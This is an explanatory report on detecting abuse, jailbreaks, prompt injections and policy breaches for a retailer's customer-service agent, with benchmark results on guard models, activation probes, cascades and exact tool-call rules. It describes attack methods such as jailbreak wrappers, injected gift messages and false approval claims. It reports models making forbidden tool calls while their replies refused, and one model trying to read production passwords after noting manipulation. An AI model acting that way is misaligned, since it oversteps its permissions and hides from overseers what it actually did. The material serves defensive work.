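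The choice of guard matters a great deal. ShieldGemma-2B, a small guard from Google, caught only 18.3% of the harmful prompts. Some scores are low because the benchmark counts things like plagiarism and spam as harmful, and not every guard is designed to flag them. The mode matters too. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard's recall on input would have been 82.3%.

Qwen3Guard's 0.0% false-positive rate comes from only 300 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, a company that receives 10,000 harmless messages a day would get 130 false alarms. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline prompts, so their test can't show how often a guard flags harmless messages that sound angry, quote an insult or use dialect.

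Hate speech was harder to detect than most of the other categories. Qwen3Guard caught 85.0% of the hateful prompts, Ministral 3B 91.0%, GPT-5.2 64.4% and Llama Guard 4 42.2%. Each figure is based on 100 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. The scores may be low because hateful prompts are mostly statements, while prompts in other categories tend to ask for something harmful. The output set contains no hate speech, so the benchmark doesn't directly test whether these detectors would catch a hateful reply from the retailer's agent.

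The researchers also found that a detector may score too well on test data written by a model from the same company. In their first run, Ministral 3B beat the other detectors by a wide margin, with a recall of about 97%. This was suspicious because a modified model from the same company, Mistral, had written the synthetic prompts. After a model from outside the test paraphrased those 380 prompts, Ministral 3B's recall fell to 94%, while no other detector's score changed much. Ministral 3B had probably been picking up traces of the other Mistral model's writing style. If the retailer generates test insults with one company's model, it should not use them to choose between that company's guard and a rival's.

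### Jailbreaks: unusual form or harmful intent

Jailbreak attempts often look strange. An attacker may wrap a request in a long role-play, hide it in unusual formatting or claim special authority. Ordinary messages in the training data rarely look like this, so a detector can score well in training by recognising the strangeness rather than what the user is asking for. Such a detector misses attacks in forms absent from its training data and flags harmless messages that look odd.

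*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found clear signs of the first error. Meta's Prompt Guard caught every prompt based on two well-known jailbreak templates, none from two other families of attack, and 43.8% of a more varied collection. Llama Guard 4 caught only about half the prompts from one of those templates, but 54.0% of the varied collection.

Waibl and colleagues tested for the second error by putting harmless requests into the same wrappers as harmful ones. They labelled a harmless request as harmless regardless of its wrapper. Their 19,049 prompts came from four datasets, including one they built themselves using 13 attack techniques. They also ran a smaller test on prompt injection, described below. The table compares the two leading specialised detectors with a general model.

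| Detector | Jailbreaks: recall | Jailbreaks: false positives | Injections: recall | Injections: false positives | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 |

Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, had the highest recall on jailbreaks, but it also flagged most of the harmless requests in the same wrappers, so it was mainly detecting the wrapper. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for the specialised detectors and 14.2% for the general models. GPT-5.2 had 90.5% recall and a 15.9% false-positive rate, while the smaller GPT-5 mini had 81.5% recall and a 7.6% false-positive rate.

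Flagging the wrapper can be useful. Someone who dresses up a harmless question as a jailbreak may be testing the agent before trying something worse, and a security team might like to know. By the definition used here, a message written to make the agent break its rules is an attempt, even if what it asks for would harm nobody. Part of Lakera Guard's 81.9% therefore reflects a disagreement about what counts as an attempt. Customers also rarely write this way, so the rate on everyday messages should be much lower. But Lakera Guard still flagged 20.3% of the 300 ordinary harmless prompts in the input test, which is far too many for the retailer to block.

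The general models have a different weakness, which matters especially to the retailer. Waibl and colleagues asked them whether each prompt was harmful. If a customer asks the agent to play a manager who can waive any deadline, the request isn't harmful in the usual sense, so a judge asked only about harm could reasonably pass it. The retailer needs to give the judge the agent's rules and ask whether the message tries to make the agent act outside them. The benchmark didn't test that question, so its figures can't be used to predict how well a judge would answer it.

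A more capable judge won't necessarily catch more attacks. GPT-5.4 had fewer false positives than GPT-5.2 (12.5% against 15.9%) but also caught a smaller share of attacks (86.4% against 90.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about the same share of attacks as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, with just over half the false-positive rate. When attacks used one technique that disguises the text itself, 17 of the 19 systems tested caught less than half of the prompts, and the other two also flagged most harmless text disguised the same way.

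Another approach is to update the detector continually. Chang and colleagues built GuardrailAgent, which keeps a library of known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies from research papers, and examples of replies that successful attacks produced. It compares each new message and reply with this library. If it misses an attack message but catches the resulting reply, it adds the message to the library. Starting with an empty library, it caught 3.3% of attacks at first and 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts.

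With a full library, GuardrailAgent caught 93.9% of attacks on one of three older models, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4 and 39.6% for OpenAI's moderation service. The researchers were testing their own system, and they had filled its library from widely used jailbreak collections, which probably helped it catch the well-known attacks in the test. The feedback idea also works only if the check on replies detects the damage, so it can miss attacks on a company like the retailer. A polite promise of a 90-day return looks nothing like the harmful replies in the library.

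### Injected instructions: who wrote the text

Prompt injection detectors often rely on the same kind of shortcut, sometimes on a single word. Many attacks tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, so a classifier can learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, showed that a leading encoder flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning. They then wrote NotInject, 339 harmless texts containing words that are common in attacks. Each of the four open-source detectors they tested classified less than 60% of these texts correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

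To reduce bias against trigger words, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the encoder flagged revealed a bias. They had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts around the flagged tokens, added these to the training data and trained the encoder again. The retrained detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary text and harmless text with trigger words. They published the method in *PIGuard*, under the detector's current name.

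In the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections, with a false positive rate of 0.3%. No general model caught more than 69.2% of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the general models, because they were again asked about harm, and an instruction to forward an email isn't obviously harmful. Both test sets were also public by 2024, when PIGuard's developers collected 20 open datasets for training, so PIGuard may have been trained on some of the test prompts. It usually takes about 0.03 seconds, although a set of very long prompts raised its average to 0.21.

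But even a detector that understands the words perfectly can't classify every case correctly if it reads only the text, because it has to treat a sentence the same way wherever it came from. The agent should follow the instruction "email me a copy of the receipt" when it comes from a customer who has passed the identity check, but the same sentence is an injection when it appears in a gift message that a stranger attached to the order. The detector could also mistake the returns policy for an injection, since it is full of instructions the agent is supposed to follow, such as "ask for a photo before refunding damaged items".

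The most convincing injections may contain no command. The gift message that poses as a warehouse note about approved refunds would be normal in a real warehouse record, and only the field it came from shows that it's fake.

The harness knows the source of each piece of text, so it can use that knowledge in several ways:

- It can run the injection detector only on text that outsiders could have written, such as gift messages, reviews and web pages. This avoids false alarms on the retailer's own policy.
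- It can give a judge model the source along with the text and ask whether the text belongs there. A gift message has no reason to mention refund approvals.
- It can apply stricter rules to less trusted text, regardless of any detector's score. For example, nothing in a gift message should count as evidence that a manager approved a refund.

Research supports taking context into account. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) trained a detector on attacks and harmless texts written for a particular application, and report that this greatly reduced missed attacks and false alarms on their own test data. *ROPE* (2026) bases its defence on rules about where text comes from. All of this depends on accurate source labels for each field of a tool result.

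### Which detector for which job

The benchmark's limits affect how far the retailer can rely on its rankings. Waibl and colleagues did not test attacks spread over several turns, agents that use tools, or real traffic from a live product. They ran the jailbreak and injection tests only once, and they themselves checked the quality of the synthetic data. The delays they measured also depend on their hardware and network. The results are good enough to draw up a shortlist, and the retailer would then test two or three candidates on its own messages.

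| Job | First choice | Main reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or abusive replies | Guard model, strict mode | As accurate as the best general models and faster | No independent test on hateful replies |
| Abuse from customers | Guard model, without automatic blocking | Fast, and newer ones cover many languages | Errors on dialect, quotation and reclaimed words |
| Jailbreak attempts | Judge model with the retailer's own question | Far fewer false alarms on odd but harmless messages | Slow, and untested on attempts to get around company rules |
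| Injections in outside text | Small encoder, plus source labels | High recall with few false alarms, in a fraction of a second | Untested inside a working agent |

Although it is a second choice, a small general model such as Ministral 3B finds harmful content almost as well as the best guards, and a company that uses one as a judge can change the question without training anything. Ministral 3B's 6.9% false-positive rate on replies is too high for blocking them automatically, but may be acceptable for choosing which stored conversations a person should read.

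The specialised jailbreak detectors were typically 37 times faster than the general models. The retailer could run an encoder on every message and send only the flagged ones to a judge. Most customers would then wait a few hundredths of a second, and the judge could clear many of the false alarms. Attacks that the encoder missed would never reach the judge, so the encoder would need a low threshold. The retailer would also have to check that it wasn't flagging so many messages that the time saving disappeared.

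## Reading the model's internal activations

The detectors in the last section all read text, so the retailer has to run a second model over every message or reply. A probe avoids most of that work because it is a small classifier that takes as input numbers the agent's model has already computed while processing the same text.

### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Beam, a model from Reflection AI, each list has 5,120 numbers. Activations depend on the surrounding text as well as the token, so the activations for "kill" differ between a question about killing a computer process and a threat to a courier.

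The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, turns the activations for one token into a score:

score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. With only three activations, if h = (0.8, −1.0, 2.0), w = (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) and b = −1.0, the total would be 1.2 − 0.5 + 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.7, and the score would be 0.85.

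To train the probe, engineers run labelled conversations through the model and save the activations. They then adjust w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until harmful text scores high and harmless text scores low.

Training a probe is difficult because it scores every token, while a label usually covers a whole conversation. Suppose two customers open with the same polite paragraph and one of them goes on to threaten the staff. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, because it appears once under each label. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), describes two changes that address this. The first averages the probe's output before the sigmoid over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot raise a flag. The second gives most of the weight in training to the highest-scoring tokens, so that the probe can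 rate the polite opening as harmless without a penalty. Each change reduced the share of recorded attacks that got past the probe, and the two together worked best.

Probes need very little computation. The same paper estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

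Another reason to read activations is that a model's text may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning could miss a plan that never appears there. However, most of the evidence below concerns users who misuse a model, and it is an open question whether probes would still work on a model that was trying to evade them.

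### Who can use a probe

Only the organization that runs a model can access its activations, whether that is the model's provider or a company hosting a model with downloadable weights. A retailer that calls a closed model through an API gets text back and cannot attach a probe.

The provider may run its own probes, as Google does on Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks. But these probes are built to detect the harms that worry the provider, and they would not flag a reply promising a 90-day return.

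A customer of a closed API could get around this by running the agent's conversations through a second, open-weight model that it hosts itself, and probing that model instead. There is some evidence that this could work. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran conversations written by a DeepSeek model through Beam, and a probe on Beam detected harm in them about as well as in Beam's own conversations. But the retailer would again be paying for a second model, which would cancel most of the saving.

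A probe's weights also fit the activations of one particular model, so a retailer that switches models has to train a new probe. Like other classifiers with fixed categories, a probe needs retraining when the policy changes, so it suits abusive language better than the rules on returns, which change more often.

### Why long inputs are hard

The token scores still have to be combined into a single score for the whole text. Averaging, the obvious method, works on short messages but fails badly on long ones. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens sits inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens. If each harmful token scores +5 before the sigmoid and every other token scores −1, the average is −0.999, compared with −1 without the request.

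Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026). They trained probes to recognise requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts and conversations. They then tested the probes on prompts that were mostly program code, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

They compared several ways of combining the tokens:

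- A **linear probe with averaging** treats every token equally.
- An **attention probe** computes a second number for each token, which determines how much that token counts in the average. A suspicious phrase can then outweigh the text around it. With 900,000 other tokens, though, many tiny weights can still add up to more than a few large ones.
- A **MultiMax probe** has several scoring heads, takes the single highest token score from each, and adds them up. Harmless text cannot dilute the result, but a longer text offers more chances for one token to score high by accident.
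- A **rolling attention probe** computes the weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. A flag then needs several suspicious tokens close together.

The table compares these designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a judge. The weighted error in the last column combines nine tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

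| Detector | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.4% |
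| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.0% |

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The rolling design did almost as well when trained only on short prompts. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also found versions of MultiMax, and its best result had a weighted error of 2.5%.

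Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error in Kramár and colleagues' results, although they write that one of their probes outperforms every language model they tested. The differences among the best detectors are small compared with the uncertainty, so it is safer to call the probe comparable to Flash at a far lower cost. The probes were clearly worse than Flash on attacks spread over several turns. They also don't greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the rolling probe missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%.

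A company training its own probe should work on the design first, because choosing a better design helped much more than training each probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the one that scored best on a separate test.

### A probe with a memory

The Gemini probes read only what users sent. An agent's session also contains the model's reasoning, tool calls and results, and harm can begin or end at any point. Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues described in November 2026, checks for misuse of Beam in cyberattacks by scoring the whole session as it happens.

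For each token, the probe takes the 5,120 activations entering one layer near the middle of its search range and compresses them into 64 features. A recurrent network uses these features to update a memory of 128 numbers, which it carries from token to token throughout the session. The probe computes its score from this memory, so a request to overwrite a database can score differently after a suspicious opening than after an ordinary one. Because the memory has a fixed size, the work per token stays the same however long the session gets. The probe has 349,697 parameters.

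The training data came from 52,387 sessions with a median length of about 18,600 tokens. The sessions came from real deployments, vendors and an automated attacker that Reflection AI built. A language model divided each session into chunks of one request, action or explanation. A judge model then worked through a series of policy questions about each chunk, and left the chunk unlabelled if the possible answers led to different verdicts. This produced 1,041,072 labelled chunks. Accuracy was still improving with more data when all of it had been used.

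The probe learned to locate harm within a session because it was trained with a label for each chunk. When the researchers trained the same design with one label per session, it became slightly better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones but much worse at finding the harmful part. Locating the harm matters if the agent refuses a bad request and then returns to legitimate work, because a probe that keeps flagging the rest of the session would block a customer for no reason.

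The main test used 6,282 new sessions containing 25,004 harmful chunks. The researchers compared the probe with three general language models, each of which received the written policy and judged one chunk per call. They set every detector's thresholds so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 as text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
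| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions flagged at least once | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged at least once | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The 20-point lead is in locating the harmful chunk within a session. Kimi K3 was almost as good at detecting that a session contained harm, which would be enough for choosing sessions for a person to review.

The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, so part of its lead could have come from a looser threshold. In a fairer comparison at a stricter threshold, the probe caught 65.0% of harmful chunks and flagged 1.6% of harmless ones, while GLM-5.3 Flash, another of the language models, caught 36.8% at the same false-positive rate. The comparison still favoured the probe because it had trained on a million chunks labelled under this policy, while the language models had only the instructions.

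Most of the probe's false alarms fell in sessions that contained harm elsewhere. It flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in those sessions, but only 0.8% in sessions that were harmless throughout. When the researchers read some of the false alarms in harmful sessions, many seemed to be real harm that the judge model had missed.

Flags did not always come in time. The first flag came during the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of 2,828 harmful sessions and before that chunk in 279. In 795 sessions it came after that chunk, when an agent could already have run a harmful command, and the remaining 168 sessions got no flag.

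An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had also made 15,507 attacks on Beam, of which 1,282 succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful attacks, and the probe flagged all but 87 by the end of the reply in which the attack succeeded. Counting the flagged attacks as failures cuts the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker never received feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would detect attacks designed to evade it.

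### Where text classifiers did better

The probe flagged 18 (0.56%) of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens. The three text classifiers flagged between zero and three. They scored each session as a whole while the probe scored every token, so the probe had many more chances to flag a session wrongly. Even so, a company that wants to interrupt as few legitimate users as possible would prefer the text classifiers' lower flag rate.

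Text classifiers also did better than the probe on standalone requests when false alarms had to be rare. Alfano and colleagues tested all the detectors on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless questions about security. At the stricter setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 15 harmless questions, while GLM-5.3 Flash caught 62.2% and flagged only two. Across false-positive rates up to 10%, all three text classifiers scored higher than the probe. The probe was trained on long agent sessions, so single questions differed from its training data.

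A probe trained only on the automated attacker's sessions worked well on new sessions of the same kind, but much less well on real deployment and vendor data. Adding deployment and vendor data to the training set closed much of the gap. A retailer that hosts its own model could cheaply generate thousands of simulated conversations with abusive customers, but a probe trained only on those would probably do worse on real ones.

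### What a probe costs to run

A probe adds almost no arithmetic, but the serving software has to copy the activations, score them and hold back each token until its score arrives. Alfano and colleagues measured the effect of this extra work with Beam running on four GPUs and serving 64 users at once.

| | No probe | Probe on a shared GPU | Probe on a fifth GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of total output | | 4.8% | 0.6% |
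| Median time to the full response | 3.16 seconds | 3.72 seconds | 3.50 seconds |

The 0.6% figure excludes the cost of the extra hardware. With the probe, five GPUs produced slightly less than four did without it, so output per GPU fell by about 20%. A company that can accept somewhat slower replies can spend less by sharing a GPU, which raised the median wait for the first token from 0.288 to 0.385 seconds.

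Reflection AI took these measurements on its own system, using top-end hardware, but they show that probing every token of a large model is practical. The company has published instructions for adding the probe to SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models.

### Cascades

A cascade screens everything with a detector that needs little compute, then passes only what it flags to a second detector that needs more. The encoder-and-judge arrangement suggested earlier for jailbreak attempts is a cascade, and a company that hosts its own model can use a probe instead of the encoder.

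Suppose the retailer's agent handles a million messages, and a judge model costs $0.107 per 1,000 checks, close to the price of gpt-oss-120b in the comparison of 33 detectors. Checking every message with the judge costs 1,000 × $0.107 = $107. If the first stage forwards only 5% of the messages to the judge, checking those 50,000 costs 50 × $0.107 = $5.35.

This calculation leaves out the first stage, which can use more compute than the second. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade of two text classifiers, with the first about a third the size of the second. The second read only about 10% of the traffic, so the first accounted for roughly 77% of the total compute. Replacing the first classifier with a linear probe cut the total by a factor of eight.

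Their system protects Claude against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table shows how it developed. A serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in detail.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
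| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Reading the input and output together made the system harder to evade, because some harmful replies look benign without the question. The last three systems had so few weaknesses that the differences between them could be due to chance, but the fall in cost is much clearer.

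Anthropic ran the last system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 without acting on its decisions. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. In a million queries, that is 55,000 reviews and 500 refusals, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe flagged. Anthropic did not report recall, which would require knowing how many queries were harmful. The number of weaknesses that paid attackers found measures how hard the system is to break, rather than its recall.

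A cascade's recall is lower than that of either stage, because both stages have to flag a violation. If each stage has 95% recall and their misses are independent, the cascade's recall is 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. Out of 1,000 violations, the retailer would miss about 98, compared with 50 if it used the first stage alone.

Independence is close to the worst case here. The pair would catch 950 violations if both stages missed the same 50, but only 900 if each missed a different 50. Detectors that miss different violations therefore lose more in this kind of cascade than similar detectors do, although that difference is usually an advantage.

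The retailer can recover some of the lost recall by lowering the first stage's threshold. If the first stage had 99% recall, the two stages together would reach about 94%. If it then sent the judge 10% of messages instead of 5%, the judge would cost $10.70, still a tenth of the original price.

Another remedy is to combine the two scores so that the second stage can't simply overrule the first. For queries that the probe sends to the second stage, Anthropic's system averages the two detectors' scores before the sigmoid, giving the probe 55% of the weight. An extreme probe score can then outweigh a borderline score from the text classifier. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, averaging a probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and the text classifier were less closely correlated,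 which suggests that each detected signs of harm that the other missed.

The Gemini cascade also lets the probe alone settle clear cases in both directions. The system allows anything that scores below a lower threshold, flags anything above an upper one, and sends only the uncertain middle to a language model. A violation that scores above the upper threshold therefore needs no confirmation, so the 90.25% calculation no longer applies. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The retailer should set the upper threshold carefully, because no second detector checks those flags before they take effect.

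Cascades can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal agents. Activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

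## Catching policy breaches in tool calls and workflows

A call to refund $60 on order 4471 looks the same whether the kettle arrived 12 or 41 days ago, so a detector of harmful content would flag neither. To catch a refund made too late, a check has to compare the call with the retailer's records and the agent's earlier actions.

### Harmless text, forbidden action

An agent's reply may not match what it did. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools that opened sensitive records in fields such as medicine and law, then tried to persuade the models to use them. When the system prompt told the models to verify authorization first, they still made a forbidden call and then refused the request in the final reply in 219 runs, about 5% of the attacks with that prompt. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 211 of the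 266 runs where its reply refused. Some of its replies masked personal details that its tool calls contained in full.

Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because a model may have read a record and then declined to share it. But if the agent has already paid a refund, a refusal in its reply doesn't reverse the payment, and a filter on replies would let that reply through. The tests date from February 2026, so newer models may do better.

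In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the user's message was an attempt at manipulation. It still tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The controls blocked it. Across the tests, blocking reduced leaks of personal data for all six models but had no measurable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls (the tests could have missed a change of less than about 10 points). The retailer can't assume that an agent will stop trying after a few refusals.

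Guard models built for harmful content are a weak substitute for such controls. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of violations and found that it flagged 85% of them, with a false-positive rate of 9%. Ray also tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant text to redirect the agent. It flagged only 54% of the attackers' goals, with a false-positive rate of 10%.

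The AgentDojo set was small, with 35 attack goals and 97 ordinary tasks, and the guard read each one as a bare instruction without any tool calls or conversation. That left out who had written the instruction, which can decide whether it is an attack. Ray tested the effect of this information with 123 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same tool call and text, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that read only the call could do no better than 50% at picking the unauthorized one. With the context, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 96.7%, but a 3-billion-parameter model made little use of it and scored only 56.1%.

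Detectors also struggle with records in an unfamiliar format. Pham and colleagues compared several detectors on ATBench, a set of 1,000 simulated agent traces, and on Wen and colleagues' benchmark, which pairs lists of website actions with a rule. The table gives F1 scores. The last row is calculated from the share of violations in each test.

| Detector | Built for | Agent traces | Website actions and a rule |
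|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Chat | 7.3% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | Chat | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Website actions and a rule | 7.1% | 87.6% |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent traces | 71.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5% | 81.8% |
| Flagging everything | | 66.4% | about 59% |

PolicyGuard-4B is excellent on the kind of record it was trained on but nearly useless on the other kind. The last row also shows that a score of about 60% can be worthless. Only AgentDoG-4B clearly does better than flagging every agent trace, and its developers also created ATBench.

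### What a check can guarantee

Ray also worked out mathematically which rules a check can enforce if it has to decide before each action runs. When every fact the check needs is available and correct, it can stop every breach without blocking any permitted action, but only if each breach happens at a definite step that the check can recognise from the proposed action and the ones before it. The retailer's $200 limit meets this condition because the breach happens at the refund that takes the total over $200.

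A check that runs before each tool call cannot enforce a rule that every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation email. The check has to decide on the refund before any email exists, so it may allow a refund whose email never comes or block a run in which the email would have followed. The retailer could instead ban a second refund until the email about the first has gone out, which the check can enforce. An after-the-fact check could raise an alert if a refund still has no email after ten minutes.

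If the language used to write the rules is flexible enough, no program can always work out whether a rule could ever be broken, so a rule that can never fire may go unnoticed. Ray describes a more limited language in which a program can always find such rules. That language can still express limits per customer and bans on acting after a user withdraws permission.

The guarantee weakens when the check relies on a model's judgement, for example about whether an email contains personal details. The model will miss some violations and flag some harmless emails, and the available information limits how good that trade-off can get. Getting past that limit requires giving the model more information, not adding more judges that read the same text. Setting the threshold on labelled violations that resemble future ones can guarantee an average miss rate, but this takes many examples. With only 35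 violations and a target of 5% misses, the resulting threshold blocked everything for all 23 judges Ray tested.

An attacker can also change what the judge reads. When Ray added a short false claim of prior approval to the AgentDojo attack goals, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A rule that checks the retailer's database for the approval would be unaffected by the claim.

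Finally, blocking one action changes what the agent does next. Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with a judge checking each tool call. The stricter of two judges cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. The other judge blocked 12% of calls and cut successful attacks to 30, a drop that could have been due to chance. In a rerun of 389 episodes, five attacks succeeded only when the strict judge was on, apparently because a blocked call had led the agent to act differently. The retailer therefore has to test a new check by running the agent with it switched on, because old traces don't show what the agent would do after the check blocks a call.

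### Exact rules on a tool call

Here is the retailer's refund rule in a form a programmer could turn into code. It combines the 30-day and $200 rules with some basic precautions.

```
Before running issue_refund(order, amount):

  Fetch from the retailer's own systems:
    owner, price, delivery date, return-request date,
    refunds paid or pending on this order, approvals

  REFUSE if a lookup fails or a date is missing
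  REFUSE if the verified customer is not the owner
  REFUSE if the agent has not looked up this order
         in this session
  REFUSE if the return request came more than 30 days
         after delivery

  total = refunds paid or pending + amount

  REFUSE if amount <= 0 or total > price
  REFUSE if total > $200 and no approval covers it

  Otherwise record the refund as pending, then ALLOW
```

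The next table shows how the rule applies to three calls. In each, the verified customer owns the order, the agent has looked it up, and no approval is on record.

| | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and amount | 4471, $60 | 4471, $60 | 5120, $150 |
| Price paid | $60 | $60 | $320 |
| Days from delivery to return request | 12 | 41 | 9 |
| Earlier refunds | $0 | $0 | $150 |
| Total after this refund | $60 | $60 | $300 |
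| Result | Allowed | Refused: over 30 days | Refused: over $200 without approval |

The rule's total includes pending refunds because a refund service can time out after paying. The agent may then try again, as the agent that opened 43 duplicate support tickets did. The software must add up the total and record the new refund as a single operation. Otherwise, two $150 calls made at the same moment could both pass.

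The rule works only if its records are accurate. If the agent itself enters the date of the return request, it can enter one that falls within the 30 days. And if the rule refuses a refund whenever a lookup fails, an outage in the order system stops every refund, including legitimate ones. The retailer needs a way for staff to take over during an outage.

### How well exact rules worked in simulated customer service

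*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a larger scale with tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company under written policies. The researchers turned the parts of the policies that could be enforced by checking tool calls into 45 rules, which a language model drafted and people corrected. The rules are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, which let the researchers prove that their checking program applies the rules exactly as written. The proof doesn't show that the rules match the original policies.

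Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. When the models ran without checks, a judge model flagged 131 of the 1,346 episodes it assessed (9.7%) as containing a policy violation. The researchers then replayed the unguarded episodes through their rules and found at least 33 forbidden calls across 28 episodes that had changed a record. The two counts differ partly because the judge covered requirements that the rules left out, and partly because it made mistakes. The researchers also couldn't tell from the replay whether a customer had confirmed an action.

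With LeanGuard running, the researchers sorted the calls it stopped into five categories. A call could fall into more than one.

| Category | Example | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid call | Using a tool the agent doesn't have | 551 |
| Wrong state | Returning an order before delivery | 157 |
| Wrong sequence | Cancelling a flight before looking it up | 411 |
| No authority | Changing another customer's order | 572 |
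| Prohibited by policy | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | 313 |

The "no authority" category includes 338 attempts to change a record without the customer's confirmation. LeanGuard stopped all of them, so the total doesn't measure harm, and it counts each time an agent repeated a blocked call. Even so, a missing confirmation is probably one of the first things a company should check for. A confirmation in LeanGuard covers one exact action and works only once, so a customer's "yes" to one exchange cannot authorize another.

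LeanGuard was tested in two versions. One sent the agent only a notice that the call had not run, while the other also included the rule the call had violated and a hint.

| | No checks | Refusal only | Refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes flagged by the judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail tasks completed | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |

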